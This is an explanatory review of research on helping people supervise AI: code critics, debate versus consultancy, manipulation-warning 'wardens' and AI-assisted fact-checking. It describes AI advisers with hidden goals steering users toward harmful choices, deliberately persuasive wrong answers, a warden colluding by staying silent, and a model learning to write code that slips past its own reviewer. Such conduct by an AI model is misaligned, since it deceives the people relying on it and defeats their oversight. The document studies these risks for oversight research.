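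CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code, but the Codex reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the program. In the company's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access. Further training then made it less likely to post wrong or unimportant comments.

The team accepted a modest loss in recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer catches) for the sake of precision (the share of its comments that are right). They argue that developers will bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. In their view, a comment is worth posting only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost, so the reviewer should maximise

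P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a week's code changes contain 20 serious bugs, and a developer has three hours to review a critic's comments. She needs five minutes to confirm a real bug and ten to dismiss an invented one, because it is harder to be sure that nothing is wrong. The critic has a cautious setting and an exhaustive one.

| | Cautious | Exhaustive |
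|---|---|---|
| Comments | 15 | 90 |
| Real bugs among them | 12 | 18 |
| Invented bugs among them | 3 | 72 |
| Time to check them all | 1.5 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Real bugs confirmed in three hours | 12 | 4 |

The exhaustive setting finds 50% more bugs than the other setting, but the developer confirms only a third as many as she would with the other. If she checks the comments in random order, she has time for about 20 of the 90, and 16 of those are false alarms. She may also start dismissing comments without checking them properly, and so miss some real bugs that the critic found.

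Sorting the comments to put the most likely bugs first would help. She might also decide to spend another 12 hours finding the exhaustive setting's six extra bugs, or two hours per bug. Two hours is too long to spend on a web page layout bug, but very little for one that lets strangers into a bank account. So favouring precision makes sense as a default for busy developers, but not for every piece of code. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust the balance. OpenAI favours recall when it uses automated checks to train its models, because it considers false alarms more acceptable there.

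Real comments can take much longer than ten minutes to check. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour that it was right. She added that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain.

### How often people act on the comments

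According to OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. This is probably the best available indication of the reviewer's precision in use, but it is rough, because an author may ignore a good comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a bad one.

Studies of public projects give very different figures for how often AI review comments are useful, largely because they count different things. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 53,086 comments by three AI tools, including Codex. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or said the problem had been fixed. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter test in 300 projects. For comments that proposed replacement code, they checked whether similar code ended up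 in the merged program.

| Study | What counted as success | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marked it resolved or reported a fix | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Code close to the suggestion was merged | 16.6% |

The 71% is probably too high, because anyone can mark a discussion as resolved without fixing anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that such rates need further validation before they count as evidence of a repair.

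The 16.6% adoption rate understates how often the AI's critiques were useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had not adopted. In 24% of these cases the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the critique had still worked. In 28.7% the suggestion was wrong. If the sample is typical, about a fifth of all the AI suggestions led to a different fix, and almost a quarter were wrong. Developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions made by people, though part of the difference may be that they accept a colleague's proposal more readily.

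*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. This difference is weak evidence about review quality, because people may choose to review changes they already want to merge, and rejecting a bad change is a success.

Most developers seem to check the comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which 93% of 2,590 respondents had seen an AI tool comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Of about 1,200 who answered a question on how they responded to such comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. This checking should help catch invented bugs, but it doesn't address bugs that the critic never mentioned.

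### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes the code and reviews it, it may make the same mistake twice. This is most likely when the mistake comes from a misconception. For example, a model that has incorrectly learned that a software library ignores time zones will probably write code on that assumption and then approve it. If the model only left out a step, it may well catch the omission when it reviews the code.

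Some evidence suggests that models can find many of their own errors. Saunders and colleagues had a model critique its own summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws in them. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise them improved faster. CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT's work, although both started from the same trained model. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed that it was serious in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters who saw critiques rechecked only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

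Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for those written by people. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer caught fewer in Codex's code than in people's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation to work with. Blind spots shared by author and critic could explain this, but the bugs in Codex's code may also have been harder to catch. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern. AI comments led to related changes in 30.9% of discussions about AI-written code, where the author and critic were nearly always the same agent, and in 24.5% of those about human-written code, though this may just be because agents are more willing than people to act on comments.

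None of these comparisons can settle the matter. A bug that both author and critic overlook produces no comment, so it doesn't affect the share of comments that people act on. The test on known bugs counts some misses, but its bugs came from comments that an earlier version of the reviewer made and people confirmed, so it excludes any bug that every version overlooks.

Better evidence would come from bugs found in other ways, such as by users after a release. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and other things may have changed at the same time. They are also watching for a worse possibility, that the model learns to write code in ways that get past its own review, but they have no direct way to measure this.

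Developers are most exposed to such errors when the reviewer finds no problems, as happens with 64% of the pull requests that Codex writes alone. Trębacz says that people have already started to rely on the reviewer to verify their code. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious bug, and a developer reading without help would catch half of them and let 10 through. If a critic flags 12 of the 20, and she confirms those but stops reading the changes it passes, 8 get through. If she keeps reading those changes as carefully as before, only 4 get through, provided that the bugs the critic misses are no harder for her to spot than the rest. If she would miss all of those bugs too, 8 still get through.

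## One adviser or two: arguments for and against an answer

A critic can mislead a supervisor who knows less than it does. One possible remedy is a second AI that is rewarded for correcting the first. The supervisor, called the judge in these experiments, then hears a case for each side and decides between them.

### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, to defend their own answer or attack the other's. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because only one system can win, each gains from exposing the other's mistakes. The researchers meant debate mainly as a way to train AI, with the judge's verdict as the reward.

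The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that when two AI systems argue before a human judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth should be the best way to win. The paper supports this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but only experiments can show whether it holds for human judges.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would choose Alaska for a bad reason, so the exchange should continue until neither side can add anything that would change her mind.

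Researchers need a comparison with a single adviser to find out what a second one adds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a protocol called consultancy. The judge sees two possible answers, one of them right. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of the two, chosen at random. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time, and tries just as hard to win when doing so. The judge asks questions and the consultant replies until the judge decides.

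Consultancy represents the worst case of training an AI on human approval, in which the AI learns to sound right whether or not it is. Most real assistants are right more than half the time and don't try to deceive, so an experiment in which debate beats consultancy doesn't show that debate beats asking an ordinary assistant.

### A debate about an alien ship

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a written debate about a science-fiction story in which an alien ship has captured some people. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. In both answers, it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, to its masters in the right answer and to bounty hunters in the wrong one. A judge who hasn't read the story would have to choose between them.

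The adviser for the right answer quotes the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased. This adviser adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The adviser for the wrong answer quotes the same plea and argues that anyone who insists on unharmed captives is probably a bounty hunter. The judge still can't decide, because the quotation fits both answers and no quotation can prove that something is missing from a story.

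In the second round, the adviser arguing for the bounty hunters quotes a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The line suggests that the ship was a trap but doesn't show who set it. The other adviser quotes the ship's assurance that "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." To decide, the judge now needs to know only that this quotation is genuine, because it states the masters' purpose, and that purpose isn't a bounty hunter's.

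With a single consultant arguing for bounty hunters, she might never have seen that line. Even if she had asked what the masters wanted, the consultant could have answered by pointing to the rabbits.

### Four years of mixed results

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from showing them arguments for each answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 online workers to answer questions from QuALITY, the story collection Bowman and colleagues also used. Judges had 90 seconds with a story and chose between two answers. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and in a third they saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments, each up to 500 characters long.

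The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. The researchers sorted the questions into three groups by how they had chosen the wrong answer. In every group, judges with arguments did slightly worse than judges with quotations alone, by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments.

The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, including those about the alien ship. This time 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each verdict. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the arguments and counter-arguments too, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. They abstained in the remaining cases. The difference was not statistically significant,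 and it disappeared when the team gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with a different design. They recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. A judge could ask questions and extend the debate for as long as she liked, but her score fell slightly as the debate went on.

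Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. In more than half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debates were also shorter than consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. In the consultancies, they rejected its wrong answers 87% of the time but accepted its right ones only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could easily spot GPT-4's clumsy lies, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts.

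The judges' scores are less flattering than their accuracy. A judge stated how probable she thought each answer was, and her score was

log₂(probability she gave to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times she extended the session).

A judge who immediately called both answers equally likely would score −1, and one who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3. The average score was −0.89 for human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 for human consultancies, GPT-4 debates and GPT-4 consultancies. In those last three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by calling the answers equally likely at the start. These judges often found the right answer, but they took a long time and were too confident when wrong.

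In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got debate to work with AI advisers. The advisers were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each statement, the system generated 16 candidates and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story, which was again hidden from the judges. The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits and collected 953 verdicts. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

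These judges were also better at recognizing when they might be wrong. In the debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A supervisor could use a similar confidence threshold to decide which outputs to send to an expert.

However, an AI that was given the whole story and asked directly for the answer was right 92.5% of the time. The debate results therefore matter only when such an AI can't be trusted to answer honestly.

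### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 72–74% (quotations only) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes | 74.8% (quotations only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | None | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | None | 80% (one adviser) | 78% |
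| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | None | 78% (one adviser) | 88% |

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the best quotations from both sides and some time with the story. The later teams tested whether two advisers are better than one for someone who has neither. Debate could easily help in the second situation but not in the first, where a judge with five minutes and the story of the alien ship could look for the masters' purpose herself.

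Much of debate's benefit may come from the evidence that rival advisers select rather than from their arguments. When Khan and colleagues limited advisers to quotations, AI judges did better than when they also saw arguments, because the arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also tested an AI judge, which got 56.7% of hard questions right after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing a separate consultant for each side, and 65.7% after a debate. More than half of the improvement came from hearing both sides, without rebuttals.

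Michael and colleagues thought that questions from the judge had probably helped, but Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether judges could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Michael and colleagues also stressed that their debates had no fixed end, so a debater could never count on having the last word. This may discourage lying, but it can't be essential, since Khan and colleagues' debates always ended after three rounds.

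The skill of the debaters probably matters more. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters revealed about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and often repeated quotations they had already used. Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters quoted the story more, and more accurately. They also led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones, though Khan and colleagues measured this trend only with AI judges. Michael and colleagues' results point the same way for human judges, who were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when the advisers were human rather than GPT-4.

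Some of the judges' mistakes might be avoidable. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round. Stronger debaters would leave out important evidence less often, but the dishonest debater would improve too, perhaps by finding tactics that no student debater has thought of.

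### Knowing more and thinking better

In the experiments where debate helped, the advisers had read a story that the judge had not. They knew more than she did, but they were no better at reasoning. In 2018, when AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, Irving and colleagues had suggested testing debate this way, with a gap in knowledge standing in for a gap in reasoning ability. To try it out, they built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. When they played the game informally, they found lying extremely difficult, because the honest player could narrow the disagreement to a single pixel and then reveal it.

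Hiding the story from the judge lets researchers ask her questions whose answers they know but she can't find alone. But it also makes her task unusually easy once the right evidence appears, because she could have answered the question herself by reading the story. A single sentence from the story can give her the information she lacks, and a program can confirm that the sentence appears there.

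Now suppose she has a complete 30-page proof, and two AI advisers disagree about whether a step on page 19 follows from the one before. She can already read page 19, so quoting it doesn't help. The honest adviser has to explain the step in terms she understands, and the dishonest one can offer an explanation that sounds just as good. The dishonest adviser might also build an argument so long that neither adviser can point to the error, which is called an obfuscated argument. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem, but they used questions about short stories, which leave little room for it.

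The closest evidence so far comes from McAleese and colleagues, who tested people on pairs of competition programs. People could read both programs, but critiques didn't significantly help them choose between the two. A single model wrote the critiques and nobody answered it, so this wasn't a test of debate. Still, it suggests that results from experiments with hidden stories may not carry over to proofs and code that the supervisor can read but not follow.

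Some expert knowledge may also not appear in any passage that can be quoted. Michael and colleagues note that an expert's intuition can rest on thousands of examples, and that even an honest expert may be unable to put it into a short argument.

### When the judge already has an opinion

Few people have strong views about what happens in an obscure science-fiction story, but Irving and colleagues worried that on other subjects judges would believe what they wanted to hear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Of the 68 judges, all recruited in the United States, half had mainstream views on the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, spent three rounds with one or two AI advisers,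 and then gave a second verdict. The advisers, all copies of GPT-4o, had access to the scientific sources, while the judges had to rely on what the advisers cited.

In 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The overall change in consultancy was small because accuracy shifted substantially in opposite directions depending on whether the consultant was right.

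| Share of judges' verdicts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when a consultant argued for it | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong answer, when a consultant argued for it | 39% | 63% |
| Wrong answer, in debates | 37% | 30% |

The consultant persuaded about as many judges to accept wrong answers as right ones. Its advice made people accept more answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Debate helped modestly, but judges still chose the wrong answer three times in ten.

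If judges responded the same way to a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate overall than with a debate, but they would still accept 63% of the consultant's wrong answers.

Judges with mainstream views did better with debate than with consultancy because they gave up right answers less often. Under both protocols, these judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and only 8.6% of debate sessions. For sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

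Judges were overconfident with both protocols. Rahman and colleagues measured the gap between judges' stated confidence and the truth using the Brier score, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

### A private warning

A second adviser can monitor the first instead of defending the opposite answer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model, the warden, that watches a person's conversation with an AI and privately warns the person if it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or change the other model's messages or see its private reasoning, and the person can ignore the warden's warnings.

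The 120 participants each made four decisions with help from an AI adviser. They chose between two job candidates, decided how much of a computer's files a coding agent could access, picked a strategy to present to a company's board, and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with high fees. Half the design included a warden. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, weaker model.

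Participants did what the manipulative adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some might have made the same choice without any advice, so these figures overstate how many people the adviser swayed, but the 35-point drop is large. The drop was at least 38 points in three of the scenarios. In hiring it was 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

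Unlike the judges of hidden stories, these people could see the information they needed, which was the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds. But they had no reason to be suspicious at the right moment until the warden gave them one. Wachowiak and colleagues can't yet say how much of the effect came from the content of the warnings and how much from being warned at all.

The warden also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task it sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. In the investment task it treated an honest concern with average returns as a possible trick.

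Whether a warden's benefits outweigh this drawback depends on how common manipulation is. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden with these success rates does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of advisers have a hidden goal. For most people, the share is probably lower. But one mistake is often worse than the other. When the warden made participants refuse an honest coding agent access to a folder, they typically offered to upload the particular files it needed, which was little trouble. Giving a malicious agent access to everything in their home folder could do them serious harm.

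The experiment also assumed that the warden was honest. Michael and colleagues discuss a similar assumption in legal systems where a neutral magistrate investigates the case instead of hearing a lawyer for each side. An AI magistrate would already have to aim for the truth, and ensuring that it does is the original problem. Debate is meant to work even if neither adviser aims for the truth, because each one tries to beat the other. A warden that shared the adviser's hidden goal could stay silent, and the user would probably take its silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

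## Fact-checking with explanations or with sources

In the experiments with hidden stories, much of debate's benefit seemed to come from genuine quotations, which a program could check against the text. A supervisor might therefore do just as well with an AI that finds evidence without arguing.

Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), searched the web and quoted the pages they found to support their answers. The quotations helped the people who rated the answers during training, because a factual claim is easier to judge with the relevant passage at hand. An AI can also add its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these help people check facts and which only make them agree with the AI.

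### Sending claims to the AI or to people

Researchers at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote served as the ground truth. The supervisors were online workers selected for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first round, 475 of them checked the sentences by doing their own online research and were right 75.1% of the time.

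An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. It was a version of Google's Gemini model trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, copy relevant quotations, explain what they showed and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

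Accepting all the AI's verdicts would therefore have been better than relying on the workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. So Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the workers' vote otherwise.

Suppose 33 runs remain for a sentence about vitamin C. If the AI judges the sentence accurate in 31 of them, its confidence is 94% and its verdict stands. If it does so in only 20, its confidence is 61% and people check the sentence instead.

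This rule raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, because people got about 30 more of the 280 uncertain sentences right than the AI did. However, the AI was confident about 125 of the roughly 236 sentences it got wrong, and under the rule nobody checks those. Even if people had judged every uncertain sentence correctly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

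### Quotations with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which its confidence was low. They divided a new round of workers into ten groups of about 70 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. One of these groups saw two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, a short form of debate.

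Showing workers the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Workers given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help.

| What workers saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
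| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate, calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This is possible because the AI can find a useful page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did much worse than unaided workers. Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance whenever they showed the verdict with either the reasoning or the confidence score, even though a confidence score should warn people about doubtful verdicts.

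The short debate did not change workers' accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. It had at least twice as much text as any other kind of help, so they may have ignored it.

The AI was right about only three in five of these sentences. If people responded the same way to easier sentences, the version with the verdict would lead to more correct answers than quotations alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On the full set, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, people would score about 81% with the verdict and 77% with quotations alone. Even with the verdict, they would do worse than the AI alone and miss more than half of its mistakes.

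These mistakes include accurate sentences that the AI called inaccurate. Jain and colleagues don't count the two kinds of error separately, so their results can't show how many false acceptances each kind of help caused.

### Speed and over-reliance

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar pattern with a weaker AI. They used 200 claims, half true and half false, that people had written to fool other people, using Wikipedia articles. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims.

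Without help, workers judged claims correctly 59% of the time. Workers who could read ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved for each claim were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. Workers who instead read a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same paragraphs, were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim.

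The explanations look like the better aid until the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What workers saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation followed it about two-thirds of the time. They spent no longer on these claims than on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the workers who read its explanations would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its answers unread.

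Workers who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. Spotting contradictions requires no knowledge of the subject, but it will work less often as models become more consistent.

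Showing explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The explanation supporting it only repeated that he ranked third, while the one against it gave his rank as fifth. Without the source, a reader could do little more than judge which explanation sounded better. The workers' most common method was to compare how convincing the two sides were. In about a quarter of cases, both explanations supported the same answer, which gave the workers a useful clue. They would lose that clue if the model were better at arguing for wrong answers.

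People who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, which eliminated the time saving. They were not statistically significantly more accurate than people who saw only the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for passages alone. The groups were small, but this is consistent with Jain and colleagues' later finding that showing a verdict with evidence can undo the benefit of the evidence.

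### When an explanation helps

According to Fok and Weld, an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. In their example, an AI answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthplace by highlighting the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, and the reader can verify the answer from those words alone. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the AI is right, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

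This account fits the finding that quotations helped people. It doesn't by itself explain why adding a verdict did harm, since the workers who saw the verdict had the same quotations and could have checked them just as well. They may have had less reason to check.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance on an AI as a choice about effort. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. They predict that an explanation will reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing. To test this, they asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew a path to the suggested exit, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

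The drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one. In further studies, the benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a drawn path instead of a long list of written directions like "left, up, right". People also relied on the AI less when correct answers earned them more money.

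Jain and colleagues also offered workers double pay for getting at least 80% right. Among workers with no help, this raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Extra effort may help more reliably in a maze, where anyone who follows the path will reach the wall, than in fact-checking, where someone who reads a wrong fact-check more carefully may only find it more convincing.

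*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a wider review that combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, suggests that explanations have often made little difference. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. This fits Fok and Weld's view that most explanations don't allow verification, but doesn't test that view, because the review didn't separate the explanations that do from those that don't.

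The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. One experiment gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a supervisor becomes worse at using an AI's advice as the AI becomes more capable than she is. Jain and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by giving people only the claims on which they do better than the AI. When people judged all the sentences, they never did better than the AI, even with its help.

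Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. This time, explanations went with larger gains over people alone. Explanations may have improved, but they would also produce larger gains if they just persuaded people to agree with a more accurate AI. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

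### True quotations that don't support the claim

Jain and colleagues guaranteed that every quotation came word for word from a web page, but warned workers that a quotation might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The supervisor still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

One of the claims Si and colleagues used was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. When they asked ChatGPT to argue against this claim, it cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had been there. The proposals may be real, but they don't show that a second spacecraft has visited. The claim is true but hard to support with a quotation, because a passage about the Voyager 2 flyby doesn't rule out another visit.

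A relevant quotation can also give a false impression because of what the AI didn't quote. Jain and colleagues print an example in which their AI checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The AI reasons that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and it gives a verdict of "accurate" with 95% confidence. Another quotation in its own list gives the usual amount as 5 to 50 mg. At the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well be right, but a reader who saw only the 58.8 mg figure wouldn't know that it was above the range in another source.

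As with summaries, a reader can't tell from the sources she is shown whether the AI has left something out. Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims, and people judged the remaining claims less accurately. A reader who searches again may find the missing evidence, but a page of genuine quotations gives her little reason to search.

The source may also be wrong. The debate experiments avoided this problem because their questions were about a story, and the story was the final authority on what happened in it, but the web has no such authority. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) hid where their evidence came from, but participants still tried to guess how reliable each source was.

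### Practised checkers and newer models

Jain and colleagues achieved their highest accuracy on the full set, 91.3%, when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and workers who were shown quotations voted on the rest. But these workers may have been more practised than the unaided workers involved in the 89.3% result, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part. The comparison between the ten groups is better evidence that quotations help.

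In a later round, after the workers had gained experience, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Workers now got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right unaided, but seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered this to 70.0%. The AI had stayed the same while the workers had improved, so its searches probably added less to what they could find themselves. If the AI improved faster than people did, quotations might become useful again, but people would also do better than the AI on fewer claims.

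Warren and colleagues' experiment is more recent, but it used a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, which was not a strong AI. They gave 208 online workers eight claims each, mostly from fact-checking websites, with the AI's verdict and a certainty score. Some workers also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All workers could open two documents that the AI had used. They chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

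Participants named the documents as the most useful source of information whether or not the AI was right. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. This is a sensible way to save time if people can tell when an explanation is flawed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance. This finding need not conflict with Jain and colleagues' results, because even the participants without an explanation saw the AI's verdict and certainty score.

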